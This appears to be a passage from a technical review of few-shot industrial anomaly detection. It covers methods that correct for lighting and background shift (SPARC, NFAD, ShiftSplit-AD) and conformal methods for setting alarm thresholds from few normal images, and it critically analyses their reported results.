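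### Other photographs of the same products

The large gains on MVTec AD 2 depend on how Han and colleagues chose the calibration images. They drew them at random from the normal images in the test set and evaluated the detectors on the remaining images. MVTec AD 2 can include several photographs of the same scene under different lighting, so a calibration image and a test image may show the same individual product.

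This gives SPARC an advantage it would not have with new products. Suppose the two calibration images in the worked example show bottles A and B. SPARC then changes the feature of another photograph of bottle A from (1, 1, 0.2) to (1, 0, 0.2), because it can now remove what distinguishes A from B. It does not remove what distinguishes a new good bottle C, whose feature is (1, 0, 1). Since the calibration images show only good products, this effect lowers the scores of good test images without comparably lowering those of defective ones.

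Han and colleagues ran a second test that excluded every photograph of any scene used for calibration. These are the changes in image AUROC on MVTec AD 2.

| Detector | Same scenes allowed | New scenes only |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | +14.8 | +0.6 |
| PaDiM | +21.7 | +2.0 |
| SPADE | +17.2 | +3.1 |
| AnomalyDINO | +10.3 | +0.7 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +5.4 |
| WinCLIP | +16.4 | −0.7 |
| MuSc | +33.1 | +0.3 |
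| Average | +18.3 | +1.6 |

More than nine tenths of the average gain disappeared. The average gain in locating defects, measured by AU-PRO, shrank less, from 4.5 to 1.6 points. SubspaceAD kept most of its AU-PRO gain, which fell from 8.0 to 6.7 points.

The gains from adding calibration images fit the same explanation. In the main test, the average gain on MVTec AD 2 was 4.2 points with two images, 9.5 with four and 18.3 with eight. It roughly doubled each time the number of images doubled, as one would expect if each image mainly helps with other photographs of its own scene. However, more images also let SPARC remove more directions, so this pattern alone does not confirm the explanation.

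The figures for new scenes are the better guide to how SPARC would perform on a production line. Han and colleagues defend the main test as the intended use, in which a factory calibrates on a few images from a batch and then scores the rest of that batch, but an engineer has no reason to score more photographs of a bottle that someone has already checked. Han and colleagues ran the stricter test on new scenes only for MVTec AD 2, so whether repeated scenes affected the AeBAD-S results is unknown.

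### Other ways to use the same eight images

A detector with eight extra images has more information than one without them, so part of any gain could come from the images rather than from SPARC. To separate these effects, Han and colleagues tested simpler corrections using the same images.

CORAL, an older method for adapting features, matches the mean and covariance of one set of features to those of another. With μ_d and C_d for the mean and covariance of the calibration features, and μ_t and C_t for those of the training features, it computes

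$$f' = (f-\mu_d)\,C_d^{-1/2}\,C_t^{1/2} + \mu_t$$

Another correction is to change the batch normalisation statistics. These are the mean and variance that many convolutional networks store during training and use to rescale their internal values. One control replaced them with statistics from the eight calibration images. Another mixed the two sets, giving the stored statistics two thirds of the weight, as if they came from 16 images.

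The table shows average changes in percentage points for PaDiM, PatchCore and SPADE, which share an ImageNet encoder. The first two columns cover both datasets with a shift, and the last covers only MVTec AD 2.

| Correction | Image AUROC | AU-PRO, 30% limit | AU-PRO, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +1.8 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Batch normalisation, calibration images only | −0.5 | +2.1 | +4.4 |
| Batch normalisation, mixed | +1.5 | +4.0 | +6.1 |
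| SPARC | +12.9 | +3.4 | +2.7 |

SPARC has a much higher image AUROC than mixed batch normalisation, but it locates defects less well, and its AUROC lead comes from the test that allowed repeated scenes. On MVTec AD 2, mixed batch normalisation raised the three detectors' AUROC by an average of 2.0 points when repeated scenes were allowed, while SPARC raised it by 1.9 points when the test included only new scenes. These figures come from different sets of test images, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to prefer SPARC for detecting defects on new products.

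The CORAL control is also weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues scaled every feature vector to length one, then added the identity matrix to both covariances to stabilise them. The variances of a unit-length vector's components add up to at most 1 across hundreds of components, so adding 1 to each variance swamps nearly all of them. The two adjusted covariances are then almost equal, and the correction does little more than move the mean. This may explain why CORAL gave nearly the same results for most detectors whether it used eight normal test images or all of them.

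Han and colleagues attribute SPARC's gains to the separate directions for each cell. A version with one set of directions for the whole image raised AUROC by only 0.8 points over all four datasets, compared with 4.6 for the full method. The gain also disappeared when they took the calibration images from the training set. Both results are consistent with a correction that adapts to new conditions, but also with one that benefits from repeated scenes, since separate directions for each cell can capture the details of an individual product, and the training images do not show the products in the test set.

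Another option is to start again with only the eight new images. FastRef, a few-shot detector that does this, reached 83.7% on MVTec AD 2 and 68.0% on AeBAD-S. PatchCore with SPARC reached 83.6% and 66.3%, although it also had the full training set. On VisA, where the old training images were still representative, FastRef did much worse, reaching 83.7% compared with 93.9% for PatchCore with SPARC. The controls did not include simply adding the eight images to PatchCore's memory bank, which an engineer would probably try first.

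### Defective images among the calibration images

If the calibration set includes a chipped bottle, the chip becomes one of the differences that SPARC removes at that position. Han and colleagues tested this on MVTec AD 2 by replacing some of the eight normal images with defective ones. The average gain in image AUROC across the seven detectors fell from 18.3 points to 15.0 with one defective image, 11.4 with two, 5.6 with three and 1.7 with four.

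Part of this fall comes from having fewer good images. Four good images alone gave a gain of 9.5 points, so adding four defective ones reduced the gain by about 8 points. With three defective images, the average change in AU-PRO, which measures defect location, was already slightly negative.

If one bottle in a thousand is defective, the chance that eight random bottles include a defective one is about 0.8%. Han and colleagues suggest that a factory with so few defects could use the first few images without checking them. They did not test this on an unfiltered stream, and a worn mould could damage all eight bottles.

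### NFAD

Calibration images of different bottles mix differences between the bottles with differences in lighting. *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each normal image with an altered copy of itself. The product is the same in both, so the difference between their features comes from the alteration.

The alterations are of two types. One changes brightness, contrast or colour, or adds shading across the picture. The other fills the background with plain colours or noise. For a normal image x, an alteration F and the encoder's feature z at position p, the method computes the displacement Δ and averages its products over images, alterations and positions:

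$$\Delta = z(F(x),p)-z(x,p), \qquad S = \operatorname{mean}\big(\Delta\Delta^{\top}\big)$$

The leading eigenvectors of S are the directions in which the alterations move the features most. Cao and colleagues keep 16 eigenvectors for each type of alteration, for a total of 32 out of 768 dimensions.

Like MMR, the masked reconstruction method from AeBAD, the detector trains a second network to predict a frozen encoder's features, here those of DINOv3. It scores images by the prediction error r. To score a whole image, NFAD removes the 32 directions from the error:

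$$r' = r - VV^{\top}r$$

To locate defects, the method removes less. It keeps the quarter of the directions that vary most locally, and removes even less when the error is already concentrated in a few patches, as it would be for a small chip.

NFAD reached an image AUROC of 91.0% on AeBAD-S, compared with 84.6% for MMR. It scored 95.6% on new backgrounds, 91.7% under new lighting and 86.0% from new viewpoints. The alterations do not imitate changes in viewpoint. NFAD used no images from the changed conditions, but it used all 521 training images. The same alterations could be applied to four photographs, but four would hardly be enough to train the second network.

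The artificial alterations contribute less to this result than the design suggests, because most of the benefit comes from discarding dominant directions, however the method finds them. The same detector scored 86.7% without removing any directions, already better than MMR. Removing the directions in which ordinary features varied most raised this to 90.5%, and using the altered copies to choose the directions instead added only another 0.5 points.

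Tests with artificially corrupted VisA images support the same conclusion. At the strongest setting, removal added 4.5 points for random noise but only 1.4 for brightness. The alterations for products included brightness but not random noise. On clean images, removal made no difference.

The step also helped other encoders and some other detectors. It improved results on AeBAD-S by 0.3 to 20.1 points for all eight encoders that Cao and colleagues tried. It raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.5% to 70.0%, but removing more directions eventually made PatchCore worse than before.

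### ShiftSplit-AD

*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) looks for the shift within each test image, without calibration images or artificial alterations. The method assumes that a new lamp affects many patches in a related way, while a defect affects only a few.

The method starts with an ordinary memory bank of DINOv2 features. It subtracts from each test patch its nearest stored patch and places the 256 differences in the rows of a matrix R. It then splits R approximately into two parts by minimising

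$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert R-L-S\rVert_F^2 + \lambda_L\lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda_S\sum_i \lVert S_i\rVert_2$$

Here ‖L‖∗ is the sum of L's singular values. Penalizing it makes L low-rank, so a few shared patterns account for most of L. The last term makes S sparse, with most rows equal to zero. The anomaly score of patch i is the length of row i of S, and the image score is the mean of the five highest patch scores.

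The algorithm updates L and S in turn. With λ_S = 8, a row of length 10 after subtracting L shrinks to length 2, and a row shorter than 8 becomes zero. A defect therefore appears in S only if a large difference remains after subtracting L.

On AeBAD-S, the method raised image AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, estimated by resampling, was 2.4 to 8.1 points. But the effect depended heavily on the type of defect, as the following AUROC figures (in per cent) show.

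| Defect | All differences | Sparse part only |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| Fracture | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Groove | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Breakdown | 88.9 | 78.0 |

The method improved detection where the original scores were poor and harmed it where they were good. The same happened on MVTec AD. Muhamath chose his settings on the bottles, where random noise lowered the original detector's score to 74.2% and using the sparse part brought it back up to 98.7%. On four other products without noise, using the sparse part lowered the average from 98.9% to 91.3%. With some of L added back, the average was 97.4%.

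Noise also shifted the original detector's scores for good bottles. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean good bottles, the original detector flagged every noisy good bottle, while the sparse part still flagged 5%. However, the sparse part located bottle defects much less precisely, with the area under the pixel-level precision–recall curve falling from 73.6% to 39.5%.

### Do defects and nuisance variation occupy different directions?

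Removing directions would be safe if lighting and defects changed the features in different ways. Cao and colleagues tested this by measuring what share of a difference r lies in their nuisance subspace, the space spanned by the columns of V:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert VV^{\top}r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

With 32 of 768 directions, the expected share for a random direction is 4.2%. The table gives the measured shares in per cent.

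| Dataset | Defective patches | Normal patches | Difference between their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeBAD-S | 42.0 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| MVTec AD | 46.5 | 39.2 | 64.2 |
| VisA | 36.5 | 31.5 | 48.5 |

The share for defective patches is equal to or higher than the share for normal ones. It would be well below if defects had directions of their own. The last column is stronger evidence against that premise. About half or more of the direction that separates defective patches from normal ones on average lies in the subspace that the method removes.

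Comparison with the 4.2% baseline probably exaggerates how closely defects and lighting are related. Encoder features vary much more in some directions than in others, so any two kinds of change are likely to share the dominant directions. This would also explain why NFAD worked almost as well with directions from ordinary variation. Even so, removing nuisance variation still removes the evidence of a defect.

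Measurements of SPARC's subspaces are consistent with this. With eight calibration images, SPARC removes at most 7 of 1,536 directions, which would hold less than 0.5% of a patch's squared deviation if it were spread evenly across directions. Han and colleagues found that SPARC removed 11.9% of the squared deviation of defective patches on MVTec AD 2, 6.4% on AeBAD-S, 7.2% on RAD and 19.5% on VisA. The loss was largest on VisA, which has no deliberate shift to correct.

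Removal can still improve detection when the directions overlap, because good images with unusually strong nuisance variation lose a larger share of their prediction error than the rest. If every image lost the same share, the order of the scores would not change. On AeBAD-S, Cao and colleagues found that removal eliminated 52% of the squared error of normal patches on new backgrounds, compared with 40% under the original conditions. The ratio of defective to normal error changed by about 5% or less. An individual defect that lies mostly in the removed directions can still disappear, as in the worked example for SPARC.

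Cao and colleagues therefore distinguish shift from defects by how widely a change spreads over the image, and Muhamath does the same. His measurements on bottles give this distinction limited support. It took an average of 174 of the 256 patches to account for 80% of the squared differences in noisy good images and 142 in defective ones, so the defects were only somewhat more concentrated. The defects also needed fewer shared patterns than the noise to account for 90% of the squared differences (43 compared with 48), so a low-rank part meant to absorb the shift will absorb defects too. In NFAD, sparing the most local directions and weakening the removal left AU-PRO unchanged at 90.6% on AeBAD-S and lowered it from 92.5% to 92.1% on MVTec AD.

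## Can an alarm threshold be set from a few normal images?

Even if a detector scores every defective bottle above every good one, the engineer must still choose the score at which the production line stops. AUROC doesn't help with this choice because it reflects only the order of the scores. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package for setting thresholds, notes that a threshold's false-alarm rate is usually unclear until the detector is in use.

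Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many defects once an alarm threshold is set. The study uses ISP-AD, a dataset of real production defects photographed under three optical set-ups. Under one of them, a DINOv2 memory bank built from 300 normal images reached an AUROC of 97.4%. Deng then used 150 other normal images to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. At that threshold, the detector caught only 70.7% of the small point defects. Across three random splits of the normal images, AUROC varied by about 0.6 points, but the share of point defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The AUROC also covers other types of defect, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but the wide range shows that the detection rate depends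 heavily on where the threshold falls.

### The conformal rank value

Conformal calibration sets a threshold by ranking a new image's score among the scores of known normal images. Suppose that k normal images, none of them used to build the detector, have scores s₁, …, s_k, and that a new image x has score s. The rank value of x is

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{k+1}$$

If x is also normal and the k + 1 scores are exchangeable, every order of the scores is equally likely. The new score is then as likely to be the highest as the second highest or the lowest. Without ties, p therefore takes each of the values 1/(k+1), 2/(k+1), …, 1 with the same probability, and

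$$P\left(p(x) \le \frac{j}{k+1}\right) = \frac{j}{k+1}$$

Raising an alarm when p ≤ α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α, whatever detector produced the scores. Tied scores can only lower this rate.

For example, suppose four good bottles score 2.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0. A new bottle that scores 2.8 has one score above it, so p = 2/5. A score of 3.5 gives p = 1/5, and so does a score of 100. With k images, p cannot fall below 1/(k+1), which is 20% for four images. A rule that raises an alarm only when p is 5% or less would therefore never raise one. The engineer could set the score threshold at 6 instead of 3, but the ranks of four scores can't show how often good bottles exceed 6. Getting p down to 5% takes at least 19 normal images, and getting it down to 1% takes at least 99.

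Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that a mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable. Bottles from a slightly cloudy batch of glass resemble one another, so they are not independent, but the argument still works if the calibration bottles and the new bottle are picked at random from the same batch. It fails if the engineer photographs four bottles from Monday's batch and then inspects Tuesday's.

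### Attempts to remove the limit

Some variants of the rank value can fall below 1/(k+1). *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) compares them for small calibration sets. One variant uses a random number U between 0 and 1, so a bottle that outscores all four calibration bottles gets the value U/5 instead of 1/5. At a 5% setting, the false-alarm rate is then 5%, as intended. But U/5 is below 5% only a quarter of the time, so the system would miss three out of four shattered bottles.

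Another variant fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and takes the area under it beyond the new score. This has no lower limit and adds no randomness, but Hennhöfer and Preisach state that its guarantee holds only as the number of calibration images grows large. With four scores, the part of the curve beyond the highest one depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

Changing conditions make the limit worse. If some calibration images come from an old lamp, a weighted version can give them less influence. With w for the weight of the new image and wᵢ for the weights of the calibration images, the smallest possible rank value becomes

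$$\frac{w}{w+\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose an engineer has 19 images, 15 from the old lamp with a weight of 0.1 each and 4 from the new lamp with a weight of 1 each. A new image with a weight of 1 brings the total weight to 6.5, so the limit is 1/6.5, or about 15%, instead of the 5% it would be if all the images had equal weight.

### One engineer has only one calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that someone with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for engineering models in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* and argue that small sets can fall well short of the average.

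This risk is easy to calculate if the scores are independent. Suppose the system raises an alarm when a bottle outscores all k calibration bottles. The false-alarm rate exceeds x only if all k calibration scores are below the score that a fraction x of good bottles exceed. The probability of this is (1 − x)ᵏ, the same formula as for missing a rare variant. With four calibration images, the false-alarm rate is 20% on average, but it has a 41% chance of exceeding 20% and a 13% chance of exceeding 40%.

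An engineer who wants to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most α needs k images, where k is large enough that (1 − α)ᵏ is at most 5%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) formalises this kind of guarantee, which specifies both an error rate and a confidence level. The table compares the two requirements and includes Deng's minimum numbers of images for 95% confidence.

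| False-alarm rate | Images needed for this rate on average | Images needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimums, the threshold is the highest calibration score. With 150 images and a 10% target, Deng could use the ninth-highest score, which makes the threshold less dependent on one extreme image. On new normal images from ISP-AD, the average false-alarm rate was between 4.8% and 6.8%, depending on the detector and optical set-up. On a second dataset of magnetic tiles, one of six thresholds gave 12.3%. The guarantee allows about 3% of calibration sets to exceed the target, so one failure does not refute it. The failure could also occur because the images are not independent, and the tile dataset does not record which images come from the same production unit.

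### Leave-one-image-out calibration

An engineer with four photographs can hardly set some aside for calibration, because all four are needed to build the detector. Leave-one-image-out calibration uses each photograph for both building and calibration. It builds a detector from three photographs, scores the fourth, and repeats until every photograph has a score. These four held-out scores serve as s₁, …, s₄ in the rank formula, and a final detector built from all four photographs scores new bottles.

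This is only an approximation, because each calibration score comes from a detector with k − 1 images and the new score from one with k. Suppose the four bottle photographs have a single feature, with values 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the score is the distance to the nearest stored value. The held-out scores are 1, 1, 1 and 3. A new bottle with the value 8.5 scores 2.5, because the photograph with the value 6 is now in the bank. This score does not exceed 3, so its rank value is 2/5 and no alarm sounds. Without that photograph, the new bottle would have scored 5.5.

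Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, describe a fairer comparison that scores the held-out image and the new image with the same detector. In the example, the new bottle is then scored as more anomalous than the held-out image in all four comparisons and gets a rank value of 1/5. They also treat this version as an approximation, because its scores come from several detectors with overlapping training images.

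The lowest rank value, however, does come with a guarantee. Given five good bottles, four photographed and one new, each pair can be compared using a detector built from the other three. At most one bottle can outscore all the others. If the bottles are exchangeable, each is equally likely to do this, so the probability that the new one does is at most 1/5.

Thai and Nguyen tested both versions on unaltered MVTec AD images with k = 4 and a nominal false-alarm rate of 20%. The measured rate was 21.2% for the ordinary version and 25.7% for the version with matching detectors, so the unequal detectors had kept the ordinary version's rate lower. The matched version should average no more than 20% on exchangeable images. Its higher rate suggests that MVTec AD's training and test images are not quite exchangeable, although chance may explain part of the excess.

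### False alarms on altered images

In their main test, Thai and Nguyen changed the image conditions after calibration. They used the 15 products in MVTec AD and the 12 in VisA, with five random choices of normal images for each product. Their detector resembles SubspaceAD but uses the smallest DINOv2 encoder. They kept the normal images clean and altered the test images with random noise, a slight blur, a change of brightness and contrast, or JPEG compression. The table shows the percentage of good products that raised an alarm at a nominal false-alarm rate of 20%.

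| Alteration | MVTec AD, 4 normal images | MVTec AD, 8 images | VisA, 4 images | VisA, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 34.1 | 28.1 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| JPEG compression | 33.6 | 24.8 | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| Blur | 21.9 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 9.8 |

With four normal images, noise raised the false-alarm rate on MVTec AD to 1.7 times the nominal level of 20%. With eight, the rate under noise was lower, but the threshold was also stricter. Rank values then come in ninths, so the highest level that does not exceed 20% is 1/9, or 11.1%. The rate under noise was 2.5 times that level, so the extra images did not make the threshold more reliable.

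False-alarm rates on VisA stayed below the nominal level, but the detector also missed more defects there than on MVTec AD. With four images, it caught 59.5% of VisA's defective products and 88.0% of MVTec AD's, averaged over the alterations. At nominal levels of 1%, 5% and 10%, it raised no alarms on either dataset, with four or eight images. A false-alarm rate of zero in such a test results from the limit of the rank value and doesn't measure the detector's quality.

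The overall rates also hide large differences between products. For noisy MVTec AD images with k = 4, the median product had a false-alarm rate of 21.5%, but a quarter of the products had rates above about 48%. Rates rose most for products whose good images had the largest increases in score. A new lamp can raise scores in the same way. Noise raised scores by only about 4% on the typical MVTec AD product and hardly changed them on VisA. Thai and Nguyen do not explain why the datasets differ, so an engineer could not have predicted which of the two a new product would resemble.

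### Borrowing normal images from other products

A factory that already inspects other products has many normal images besides the four of the new bottle. Scores from different products are not directly comparable, so Thai and Nguyen first rescale each score by subtracting the median of that product's held-out normal scores and dividing by their median distance from that median. A new bottle's rescaled score can then be ranked among hundreds of scores from jars, caps and labels.

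This makes low alarm rates possible. The following results, in per cent, average over one to eight normal images, with and without alterations.

| Other products | New product | False alarms at nominal 5% | Defects caught | False alarms at nominal 20% | Defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | MVTec AD | 7.5 | 40.4 | 24.2 | 75.4 |
| VisA | VisA | 6.0 | 32.0 | 20.8 | 63.9 |
| MVTec AD | VisA | 2.8 | 17.1 | 9.9 | 44.1 |
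| MVTec AD | MPDD | 3.0 | 18.6 | 15.7 | 42.3 |

The average rates are fairly close to the nominal ones within each dataset and lower when the products come from another dataset. But the comparison used images of the other products that had been altered in the same way as the test images, and a factory may not have such images. The averages also don't guarantee the rate for a new product, because rescaling does not make the scores of bottles and jars exchangeable.

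### Why four other products are not enough

We can get a guarantee by treating products as random draws from a population and computing an upper bound on the average false-alarm rate over that population. Even in the best case, where n products produce no false alarms, the bound cannot be arbitrarily low.

Imagine a population in which a share q of products always cause false alarms and the rest never do. Its average false-alarm rate is q, and the chance that n random products all come from the harmless group is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is slightly below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), this chance is slightly above 5%. A method that reported a bound below q after seeing no false alarms would then be wrong more than 5% of the time. A method with 95% confidence for every possible population must therefore report at least

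$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For the bound to be at most α, the number of products n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α). This requires at least 14 products for a bound of 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. The lowest possible bound is 52.7% with four products and 63.2% with three.

More images of the same products do not help. In the imagined population, the detector responds alike to all images of a product, so the first image already shows which group the product belongs to. A thousand more photographs of a matte cap do not show how the detector will respond to shiny glass.

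These minimums equal the number of images the engineer would need of the bottle itself, because both follow from the same formula. Without further assumptions, a factory would need 59 other products to replace 59 photographs of good bottles. The resulting claim would also be weaker, because it would apply to the average over new products, not to this particular bottle. The factory could use fewer products if it could justify a model of how they differ, for example because they are all clear glass bottles of similar shape, but it would have to check that model separately.

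### What CRESS returned

Thai and Nguyen built a procedure called CRESS (Cross-category Reliability Estimation with Source Support) to test whether existing benchmarks contain enough products.

1. Rescale the scores and divide the other products at random into three groups.
2. Use the first group's normal scores as the reference for rank values.
3. Use the second group to propose up to 20 candidate thresholds.
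4. For each candidate, measure the false-alarm rate of every product in the third group. Take the mean L̄ over these n products and add a safety margin:

$$U = \bar L + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2AM/\delta)}{2n}}$$

5. Choose the highest candidate for which U ≤ α. If there is none, set the threshold to zero, which means that the system never raises an alarm.

Here A = 3 is the number of false-alarm rates tested, M is the number of candidates, and δ = 0.05 is the permitted chance of error. Because the groups are separate, the procedure never tests a threshold on the products used to propose it.

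The third group had only three or four products. With four products and one candidate, the safety margin alone is 77%, so no threshold could pass at 20%. CRESS returned zero in all 960 configurations, and the lowest bound it found was 95.0%. The formula had already ruled out success in every case, so these are not 960 independent failures. CRESS's margin is stricter than the theoretical minimum, and CRESS would need at least 60 products in the third group for a 20% rate and 958 for 5%. But a less strict margin would not have solved the problem, because the third group could have had at most 13 products even if the other two groups had kept only one each.

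When Thai and Nguyen instead counted each image as an independent unit, the third group had 72 to 191 units, and 36.7% to 60.3% of cases received a usable threshold. Those thresholds limit false alarms only on further images from the same mixture of products.

### Percentile thresholds

A common choice is to set the threshold at a percentile of the normal training images' scores. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* uses the 90th percentile and recalculates the threshold after each correction. This implies a 10% false-alarm rate only if new good products score like the training images.

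A memory bank breaks this assumption because it contains patches from the images it scores. With a complete bank and nearest-neighbour distances, every training image would score zero, and almost any new bottle would exceed the threshold. That study's banks keep only 1% of the patches, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Held-out scores avoid the problem, but four of them are still too few. The 90th percentile of four scores normally lies between the two highest. A new good bottle has a 20% chance of exceeding the highest score and a 40% chance of exceeding the second highest, so the false-alarm rate is between 20% and 40% on average. The a contrario rule uses an assumed noise model instead of normal scores.

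### A monitored start

Normal images are scarcest before the line starts. If people inspect the first bottles anyway, each good one supplies another calibration score, and the detector can keep all four original photographs as references. Setting the threshold at the highest score from 59 good bottles keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 good bottles.

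Someone has to check these bottles for defects. If one bottle in a thousand is defective, there is a 26% chance that 299 bottles include a defective one. That bottle would probably have the highest score and set the threshold, so similar defects would pass. Han and colleagues suggest skipping the check for SPARC, but that is riskier here because one defect affects a maximum more than a correction based on several images. Checking only the high-scoring bottles would save work, because only the highest good scores determine the threshold.

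The monitored period must also represent later production, but 59 bottles from one hour may share a mould, a batch of glass and a lamp. Deng recommends counting independent units, such as batches, and considering recalibration after a change to the camera, lighting, tooling, material or process. A factory that calibrates by batch would need 59 batches for the 5% claim, which may take weeks instead of minutes.

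An engineer must also choose whether to use each checked bottle to improve the detector or to calibrate it. Adding a falsely flagged bottle to the memory bank may lower all later scores, so the old calibration scores no longer apply. The engineer can rescore the other calibration images, but the added bottle now matches its own patches, so including its score would make the threshold too low.
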